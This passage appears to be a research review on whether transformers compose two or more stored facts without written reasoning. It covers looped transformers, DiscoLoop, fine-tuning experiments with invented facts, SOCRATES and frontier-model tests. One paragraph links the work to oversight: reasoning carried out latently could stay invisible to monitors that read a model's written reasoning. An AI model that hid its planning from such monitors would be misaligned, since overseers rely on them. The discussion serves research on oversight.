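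In the new graph, each of the ten relations is a permutation, meaning that it never leads from two of the 200 entities to the same one. Two paths that start at different entities and follow the same relations therefore never merge. Someone who knows the last four relations, or even the last 40, but not where the chain stood before them still has 200 equally likely answers, and a guess is right 0.5% of the time. The early relations now matter as well. If changing one of them sends the chain to a different entity, the same later relations will lead to a different answer.

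The shortcut is mainly a risk for long chains and incomplete relations. Yao and colleagues' four-hop results are fairly safe from it because their relations were complete and, in tiers of 100 people, two starting points would lead to the same answer after four random hops in only about 4% of cases.

### Chains longer than any in training

The permutation graph has 2,000 atomic facts. Kohli and colleagues used a curriculum like that of Yao and colleagues, with 15,000 queries for each length. They added the next length whenever the model scored 95% on held-out queries of the current length, and stopped when the model reached a length it could not master.

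The model learned to solve chains of up to 13 hops when trained with six loops, and up to 16 with seven or eight. All the models did poorly on longer chains when tested with the same number of loops as in training. With extra loops at test time and no further training, the six-loop model could solve chains of up to 17 hops and the eight-loop model up to 24. Models trained with four loops or fewer did not improve with extra loops.

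The eight-loop model had trained on longer chains than the six-loop model, which could have given it an advantage. So Kohli and colleagues repeated the comparison but limited the training chains to 12 hops. The six-loop model then reached 14 hops and the eight-loop model reached 19. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned fewer hops than looped models of equal depth, and none handled chains longer than those it had trained on.

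Recall of whole queries can't explain these results. The graph contains 200 × 10^k queries of length k. The training data cover three quarters of the 20,000 two-hop queries, but less than 1% of the two million four-hop queries and a negligible share of the longer ones.

Kohli and colleagues also trained a model with a random number of loops, between two and eight, for each batch. It needed over 1.3 million steps to master chains of up to four hops, then fewer than 8,000 for each additional hop. They interpret this as the model learning a general rule and then extending it. A model that had mastered only two hops did not extrapolate to longer chains at all, so the rule seems to become general through training on several lengths.

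All these chains consist of facts that the model had practised in combination. The two-hop test covers isolated facts, but no experiment in the study tests long chains of them. The results also depend on the initial weights. When the block started with ordinary random weights instead of weights that leave its input unchanged, five runs of the same five-loop model behaved very differently, and one was stable but gained nothing from extra loops.

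The eight-loop model must average two hops per loop to follow a chain of 16, so it can't be performing just one hop in each loop. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, saw something similar in models that follow paths through a graph given in the prompt. They trained a block of two layers to find the entity eight steps away in eight loops. On some inputs it advanced mainly one step per loop, and on others mainly two.

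They then froze the weights of a six-loop version and trained small linear maps to adjust the state before one extra loop. One map made the loop advance one step with 99.6% accuracy, and another made it advance two steps with 98.2% accuracy. The same weights can therefore perform different operations depending on the state they receive.

### Too many loops

Kohli and colleagues found that running a great many loops makes the answers worse, a problem known as overthinking. They tracked the right answer's lead over its closest competitor after each loop. The lead peaked and then shrank steadily, whatever the length of the chain. Longer chains had lower peaks, so a smaller decline was enough to make the answer wrong. The model trained with a varying number of loops lost its lead more slowly than the others, but it too stopped improving on longer chains after about 15 loops.

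A model that follows a chain has to keep changing its state until it reaches the end, and then stop changing it. One simple remedy is to push the state towards a fixed point, which further loops leave unchanged, but *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that this is the wrong target when the state must keep advancing. Another is to feed the original input back in at every loop. This had helped in earlier work on other tasks, but Kohli and colleagues found that it didn't solve the problem here.

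Kohli and colleagues had more success with a rule for when to stop looping. An earlier rule, which stops once the output probabilities barely change from one loop to the next, often stopped too early, while the probabilities were still spread over many entities. They added the condition that the probabilities be concentrated on few answers. The model then used more loops for longer chains and answered more accurately. Stopping at the right time avoids the decline in accuracy but doesn't raise peak accuracy. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports the same kind of limit, a finite "extrapolation window" within which additional loops help.

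### A bridge that can be read but not reused

Fu and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, found a case where looping alone was far from enough. They built two separate graphs with the same 50 relations, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The training data contained all the facts from both graphs but two-hop queries only from the first. An ordinary looped transformer with two loops reached roughly 70% accuracy on unseen two-hop queries from the first graph and less than 10% on those from the second.

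After the first loop, the right bridge was almost always readable with the logit lens, even though the state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the bridge's input vector. This is possible because the lens takes the dot product of the state with each entity's vector and ranks the scores. Dev comes first if his score is the highest, even if most of the state points in other directions. At a similarity of 0.3, only 9% of the state's squared length lies along Dev's vector. The second loop has learned Dev's city from the clean vector and now receives that vector mixed with a lot of other content.

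To test whether this mismatch caused the failure, they took the highest-scoring entity after the first loop and inserted its input vector before the second loop. This nearly closed the gap between the two graphs without retraining, so the second loop could evidently already retrieve the isolated facts when it received the bridge as an input token. This intervention is more direct evidence than a similarity score because it changes only the bridge's format, not the stored facts.

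Their new architecture, DiscoLoop, builds this correction into training. After each loop except the last, it converts the state h into a probability p for every token and averages the tokens' input vectors W with these weights:

Φ(h) = Σ p(v) W(v)

If the state decodes to Dev with 90% probability and to Cara with 10%, Φ(h) is 90% of Dev's vector plus 10% of Cara's. The model rescales this average and adds it to the state, so the next loop receives a cleaner version of the bridge along with everything else the state contained.

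DiscoLoop reached nearly 100% accuracy on both graphs, and passed 80% on both after about 500 passes. Fu and colleagues also checked whether the model could answer its training queries after one loop. Early in training it always could, which suggests recall. This ability collapsed just as accuracy on unseen queries jumped, and it collapsed earlier and more sharply in DiscoLoop than in the ordinary looped model. Wang and colleagues saw the same change of method in standard transformers, but here it is visible in the answers themselves.

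DiscoLoop's advantage grew with longer chains. On three-hop queries from the second graph, it scored about 65%, while the ordinary looped model stayed near zero. When two-hop questions were written in simple English, DiscoLoop scored about 95% on the second graph. Like Zhang and Chen's modified looped models, it can therefore combine facts about entities that never appeared in a two-hop training query.

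The ordinary looped model's poor score seems to conflict with the success that Kohli and colleagues report, but the two tests differ. Fu and colleagues used only two training queries per ID fact, compared with 7.2 for Kohli and colleagues. Their OOD entities never appear in any two-hop training query, whereas in the 2024 graph the same entities also have ID facts. Their training was also much shorter, at 60 million examples in total (3,000 passes over about 20,000), compared with around two billion for Kohli and colleagues' two-loop model. So an ordinary looped model may be able to overcome the mismatch slowly, given more queries and more training.

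The mismatch may also explain why He and colleagues' model with shared weights could identify Cara as the bridge but not use her newly learned birthplace. If the model learned the birthplace from Cara's input token, and the bridge state still differed from that token, the second hop would fail to retrieve it. Inserting the clean vector into their model would test this.

Fu and colleagues also pretrained language models with 440 million weights on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for an ordinary looped model. The gain is small, and such benchmarks don't separately test how well a model uses facts it has seen only in isolation.

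### What looping explains about ordinary transformers

Kohli and colleagues used the same facts and queries for looped and ordinary models. The looped models' success shows that the training data contain enough information to learn a general method of composition, and that ordinary training can find one. The eight-layer comparison rules out a lack of layers or storage space as the reason the ordinary models failed. This is good evidence that an ordinary transformer keeps isolated facts where the second hop can't reach them.

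Sharing weights also reduces how much a model must store in order to compose, which makes the comparison less clean. At φ = 7.2, an ordinary transformer that composes has to store about 78,000 items, while a looped one needs only the 40,000 facts themselves. If weight decay favours compact storage, looping therefore strengthens the pressure to compose as well as making the facts available. The saving comes from avoiding duplicates rather than from storing more in each weight. According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), controlled experiments with Ouro, a family of looped language models, found about two bits of knowledge per weight with or without looping.

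Venuto and Venuto got a transformer without looping to use isolated facts in the second hop, so the success of looped models doesn't show that ordinary transformers can't do this.

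## Pretrained language models, with facts taught and facts already known

Most of the networks described so far started with random weights and learned only what researchers had invented. A pretrained language model has already been trained on a large part of the public internet, and may have learned to chain facts in the process. Researchers can test it on facts it learned in pretraining, but they can't be sure what else was in the training data. They can also teach it invented facts by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small dataset.

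Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to four language models and revised their conclusions in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025). Their models could not combine two invented facts from separate documents, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. When both facts are real, success depends heavily on the kind of question, and recent models do far better than GPT-4 did.

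### Invented couples and their birthplaces

Each chain in the main dataset links a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop query is for the birth city of Russ's spouse, so Hay is the bridge.

The models train on both single facts from each of 693 such chains. For 450 of the chains, they also train on the two-hop query, both with a direct answer and with the reasoning written out first. The two-hop queries from the other 243 chains are the test. Both facts in these chains appear in training only on their own, so the test queries are OOD–OOD. Each question comes in 30 wordings, for the same reason that Allen-Zhu and Li reworded their biographies. The models go through the resulting 68,580 training examples once.

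Because the people and cities are invented, the answers can't have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and nothing about Russ makes Showing more likely than another city. An answer doesn't count if it mentions the bridge. The two models with public weights, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, could choose only among the cities in the test. If each chain has its own city, a random guess is right about 0.4% of the time.

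Accuracy can miss weak learning, because a model might rank Showing tenth out of 243 cities and still get no credit. Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. A model can lower its loss just by learning that the answers are invented cities, so the researchers shuffled the answers among the test queries and computed the loss again. If the model had linked Russ to Showing even slightly, its loss would be lower on the right answers than on the shuffled ones.

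For Llama and Qwen, the two losses were almost identical throughout training. Without written reasoning, both models answered two-hop queries at chance accuracy, as did OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All four models could recall the single facts, and they answered the same queries well when they could write out the reasoning, though GPT-4o was oddly worse at this than GPT-4o-mini. In another test, removing all the two-hop examples from Llama's training made no difference to how well it answered without written reasoning.

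This failure is expected from the experiments on symbolic graphs, where standard transformers trained in the usual way never learned to answer OOD–OOD queries. The training data also do little to favour composition. Counting both facts in each of the 450 chains, the inferred-to-atomic ratio φ is only 0.5. Each bridge belongs to a single chain, so composing saves no storage. A model can memorise the two-hop training queries by storing 450 extra answers, whereas composing them would require a second copy of 450 birthplaces. Training also used no weight decay, which would have favoured compact storage. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio may have been too low, but they point out that ordinary pretraining text may not have a high ratio either.

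Because the chains are separate, two ID facts that share a bridge always come from the same chain, so their combination is already in the training data. The dataset therefore can't provide an ID–ID test or show whether these models would have learned to combine practised facts in new ways.

### Forcing the facts into the right layers

If a model stores Hay's birthplace in a lower layer than the one where it identifies Hay as Russ's spouse, it has already passed the birthplace by the time it needs it. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half of the fact pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues therefore argue that order can't be the only problem. They also tried to fix the order by training the marriages into layers 0 to 12 of Llama's 32 layers and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24. They then trained all layers on the two-hop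 queries and repeated the whole sequence once. The loss fell slightly but remained close to chance.

This is weaker evidence against the two-stage account than it seems. The upper layers learned the birthplace "Showing" from sentences that contain the word "Hay", so they learned to produce it from the state that the lower layers compute for that word. That state may be quite different from the one the lower layers compute for "Russ's spouse". Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with their symbolic network, where training the upper layers on isolated facts fixed ID–OOD queries but hardly helped OOD–OOD ones.

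In another intervention, Balesni and colleagues targeted the bridge, Hay, by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded the model for representing Hay in layer 10, at the last word of the phrase that describes Hay. One version scored the model's state there with the logit lens, and the other compared it with Hay's input vector. The model learned to represent the bridge on the training queries, but on the test queries the bridge was about as hard to read from the state as a random name.

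So the first hop failed too, whereas in the symbolic networks the bridge from an isolated fact is mostly readable early in training. The wording may explain the difference. In the symbolic data, the single fact and the two-hop query begin with the same two tokens. "Who is Russ married to?" and "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" have much less in common, so the model must use the marriage to answer a different question.

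### Two invented facts in one document

The models did better when each document gave both facts about a couple, first the marriage and then the birthplace. Llama's accuracy on the 243 held-out queries then rose above chance. It stayed at about the same level when irrelevant details, such as the couple's heights and love of climbing, separated the two facts. Accuracy fell when facts about three other couples came between them, and dropped to chance with facts about ten, though the loss still showed some learning.

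Balesni and colleagues count this as latent two-hop reasoning, but their explanation describes a shortcut. When the model learns to predict "Showing" near the end of a document, "Russ" is already in the text, so training can link Russ directly to Showing. The model can then answer the query without retrieving Hay. With separate documents, no training example contains both Russ and Showing. Models may also take this shortcut on real-world questions, because related facts often appear together in books and articles.

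They also gave Llama the facts in the prompt, without fine-tuning. The prompt listed facts about one relevant couple and ten others in random order, and accuracy was again above chance. This shows that the model can chain two facts in its prompt. But it doesn't have to retrieve either of them from its weights, so the result provides little evidence about how it composes stored facts.

### An invented person and a real programming language

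In the final experiment, only the first fact was invented. For example, the model was trained on the statement that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. It had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, and it was tested on who created Nadia's favourite programming language. The design adapts one by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, whose results covered only one type of entity.

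Balesni and colleagues built 17 small datasets of this kind, each with around 20 invented people, and fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3 8B on them. The training data contained only the first facts, with no two-hop examples, and the tests covered 63 kinds of question. The models correctly answered more than 99% of questions about the first fact, about 65% of those about the second, and roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. They knew both facts in at most about 65% of cases, so they combined the facts in roughly three in ten of the cases where they knew both.

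The 20% should be compared with blind guessing, which succeeds more often here than in the test with 243 cities. With about 20 people in a dataset, a question has at most about 20 different answers, so picking one of them at random would be right at least 5% of the time. The loss is more convincing because it was well below the loss on shuffled answers. Shuffled answers have the same mix of common and rare values, so a model can't get this result by favouring common answers.

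This is much stronger evidence of composition than the same-document result. Nadia appears only in the fine-tuning data, which never mention Odersky. A model therefore can't have memorised the answer or learned it from a text about both of them. It has to combine what it learned about Nadia with what it already knew about Scala.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* goes further and says it is impossible to beat chance here through shortcuts, which is too strong. In one of its examples, Nadia's country of birth is Finland, and Virtanen is a very common Finnish surname. If the names in that dataset match the countries, a model could use them to guess some countries of birth, but not favourite programming languages.

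The more general gap is the direct association that Lin and colleagues found in their simplest task. Training a model to say "Scala" after Nadia's name may also make it more likely to produce other things associated with Scala, such as Odersky's name and the year of its release. The model then only needs to tell from the question whether the answer is a person or a year. Each dataset teaches one kind of fact about its people, so a model could ignore the words "favourite programming language". A stricter test would give Nadia a favourite language and a favourite university and ask for the year each began. An association with Nadia alone would favour both years equally, so the model would have to use the first relation to choose between them.

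### From a "two-hop curse" to a warning

In the 2024 version of the study, Balesni and colleagues called the failure with separate documents a "two-hop curse". The name recalls the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Their abstract said that models "completely fail" to combine such facts, though they already knew that models succeed when the facts share a document or a prompt. The Scala result was harder to reconcile with a general inability to chain separately learned facts, because the model combines two facts that come from separate sources.

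The revised version warns about spurious successes, where a model answers a real-world question from memory or by a shortcut and researchers credit it with reasoning. It also warns about spurious failures, where an artificial training set prevents a model from doing something it can do with ordinary knowledge. The study's own first experiment may be a spurious failure, since fine-tuning on a few hundred disconnected chains is very unlike pretraining.

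The distinction matters to Balesni and colleagues because some proposals for overseeing AI systems rely on reading their written reasoning. If models couldn't combine even two facts without writing out the steps, any complicated plan would probably be visible to a monitor. Balesni and colleagues now recommend testing such monitors directly on agents that carry out whole tasks, because results on two-hop questions depend too much on the set-up.

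### Filtering real-world questions for shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tackled the opposite problem, ruling out spurious success on real facts. One example asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could get this right because many texts mention Johansson and the United States together, or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries. By their analysis, 85% of the queries in an earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts.

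Their own dataset, SOCRATES, starts from about 100,000 candidate queries based on Wikidata. They removed every query whose head and answer, including alternative names, appear in the same document in any of six public text collections, which together hold about 4.8 billion documents. These collections are only a stand-in for the models' training data, which most developers don't publish, but the main pattern persisted when Yang and colleagues extended the check to the whole web with Google Search.

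The selection left only 7,232 queries. It also excludes bridges that are obvious from the head's name, such as the country of the University of Washington. To account for guessing, the evaluation drops queries that a model might be able to answer without the head entity. The score, "latent composability", covers only the remaining queries for which a model knows both single facts. It is the share of these that the model answers correctly without naming the bridge.

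Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from nine families, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the best available. The best models scored over 80% when the bridge was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones, and models that knew more of the single facts tended to do better. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they scored much higher, and their scores varied far less between types of bridge. The researchers could also read the bridge from inside the models more often for the kinds of query that the models answered well.

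The figure for countries rests on only 166 of the 7,232 queries, while years are the bridge in 6,975. Most country queries were excluded because a university and its country's national anthem, for example, often occur in the same document. An overall average would mostly reflect the year queries, and a different selection of queries could make the same model look like a good or a poor reasoner.

Dropping queries whose head and answer share a document makes recall of that pair unlikely, but it doesn't show how often the pretraining text used each fact as the second step from another starting point. A model has probably read many sentences that identify a country indirectly and then say something about it. It may also represent a university's country as soon as it has read the university's name, so the first hop would need almost no further computation. A person's birth year is a more incidental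 detail. Either difference could explain why countries work so much better than birth years as the intermediate step, and the dataset doesn't separate them.

### Chains of numbers, elements and prize-winners

A later question set, from the period of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, uses numbers to join unrelated facts. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Others use a number to identify a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or a Nobel Prize or Oscar winner by year. Longer chains add a further step, such as finding the state's motto or the winner's birthday. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

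| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Opus 4 also did better than the newer Opus 4.5, so results don't improve steadily from one model to the next.

The results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that add the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These filler tokens contain no information about the answer, but the network processes each of them through all its layers, and later positions can use intermediate results stored in the filler tokens' states. Filler adds positions for computation but no layers, and the model still can't write down the bridge. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%.

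The design makes memorised answers unlikely, because few people would have written about, for example, the Nobel laureate of the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time, and the same holds for the intermediate steps. The set also avoids phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, so missing knowledge isn't the main obstacle for that model.

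These safeguards depend on judgement about which facts are unrelated, whereas SOCRATES relied on a search of billions of documents. There are also only a few question templates, and in most of them the bridge is a small whole number, which appears in countless contexts in training data. The 60% score may therefore not hold for chains that pass through an obscure person. The test also didn't examine the models' internals, so by the causal standard it doesn't show that they retrieve the bridge. Still, recall and guessing are poor explanations for a score of 60%, and composition is the most plausible one.

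Gemini's figures are also uncertain because users can't switch off its reasoning. The test supplied the start of each answer, allowed at most 20 tokens and counted a response as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. Hidden reasoning could still have raised the scores, though the test's author put the probability of a large overestimate at slightly under 10%. The near-chance results on four-hop questions support that low estimate, because hidden reasoning should have let the model solve many of those questions too.

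Two additional tests indicate that the difficulty lies in using one result to look up another fact. In the first, the models added two numbers that they could look up independently, such as an atomic number and somebody's age at death. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. In the second, the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, and the scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. Wang and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their small networks, which could compare two isolated facts retrieved in parallel but couldn't use one to find the other.

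The other test put complete tables of the relevant facts in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5 got all the two- and three-hop chains right and more than 75% of the four-hop chains. The network therefore has enough layers for at least some chains of four lookups when it can find each entry by matching text. Retrieving the facts from its weights in the right order seems to be harder.

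### GPT-6 Astra and longer chains

In September 2026 Subramani tried a small set of newly written questions on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. There were 24 prompts, and each model answered every prompt at least 20 times. Astra never did worse than Sol. The most informative prompts are four versions of one question. It asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one whose name a certain city's airport bears. The versions differ in how directly they identify the city:

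| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| By the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| By the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain grows, which suggests that it uses the early steps. If it just guessed a famous inventor with an airport, the description of the city should matter less. The last row is weak evidence, though, because Astra's 20% is only four correct answers. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a guess among the seven corresponding elements would be right about 14% of the time.

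Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol can manage two or three. The study is informal, as Subramani says. Each percentage in the table shows how reliably a model answers one question, not how many such questions it can answer, so it isn't comparable with the 60% for Gemini 3 Pro, which comes from a large set of different questions.

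It is also hard to be certain that Astra used no written reasoning, because the model has no setting that turns reasoning off (Willison, 2026, *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*). Subramani told it to answer immediately and relied on the reasoning token count from OpenAI's interface, which was zero for every answer.

Astra may be a looped transformer, which could explain its lead, since looping would give it several chances to retrieve a fact from the same layers. Subramani finds this plausible, but Raschka still calls the talk about Astra's architecture "rumors". Even if the rumors are true, the two models probably also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping.

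### Why real facts are easier to combine

Some evidence counts against the simplest explanation for the gap between invented and real facts, which is that fine-tuning stores facts in an inferior form. The model learned Nadia's favourite language by fine-tuning and could still use it as the first hop. In preliminary tests by Balesni and colleagues, differences in learning rate, number of passes and use of paraphrases also did not explain why the Scala questions worked and the questions about couples failed.

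The position of each fact is a better candidate explanation. In the couples data, neither test fact was used in a two-hop query. In the Scala question, only the first fact is isolated, while pretraining may well have used the second in sentences that refer to Scala indirectly. This matches the contrast between OOD–OOD and OOD–ID queries in the symbolic experiments, where the model eventually learned to use an isolated fact in the first position but not in the second. On this view, the Scala question works because the model has practised using the second fact, and it would not matter whether it learned that fact in pretraining or by fine-tuning.

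Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from pretraining. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the pretrained fact was the second one in all their mixed questions. To test the reverse order, one could teach the model an invented fact about Scala, such as the name of a mascot, and ask for the mascot of the language that Odersky created. If the pretrained fact has to come second, the model should fail, even though it knows from pretraining that Odersky created Scala. If one pretrained fact in either position is enough, it should often succeed.

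Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how the model represents the bridge. "Hay" is an output when the model learns whom Russ married, but an input when it learns where Hay was born. Nothing in training makes the two forms match. Fu and colleagues corrected this mismatch in DiscoLoop.

Frequency could matter, because every fact about an entity gives the model a chance to connect the entity's two forms. Hay is the object of one fact and the subject of another. In Wang and colleagues' graph, the average entity is the object of 20 facts and the subject of 20. Scala must appear in far more facts than that. The invented names may add to the difficulty. "Hay" and "Showing" were chosen because each is a single token for Llama, but they are also ordinary English words, so the model starts with strong associations for them that have nothing to do with a person or a city.

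The test with numbers as bridges gives some evidence on frequency. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The subset also used fewer kinds of question, so Opus 4's improvement may have another cause. Frequency alone is unlikely to be enough, because Karmim and colleagues' models had learned eight facts about each unexposed person from five differently worded biographies and still couldn't combine them.

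Models also fail on many queries made up entirely of real facts, which may be partly due to the timing of the first hop. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that models often identify the bridge correctly, but later layers don't use it. The title of their paper, *Hopping Too Late*, suggests that the first hop finishes when too few useful layers remain. That would explain why a model can learn two famous facts and still fail to connect them, but not why models fail almost every time with two invented facts.

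Position and frequency are hard to separate in pretrained models, because a fact that appears often has usually also appeared in many roles. Researchers could separate them by fine-tuning a model on two groups of invented bridges, with the same total number of training examples for each group. One group would appear in many single facts but no two-hop queries, and the other would appear in few single facts but regularly serve as bridges. The researchers could then teach the model one more fact in each position for both groups, and test which group it can reason through.
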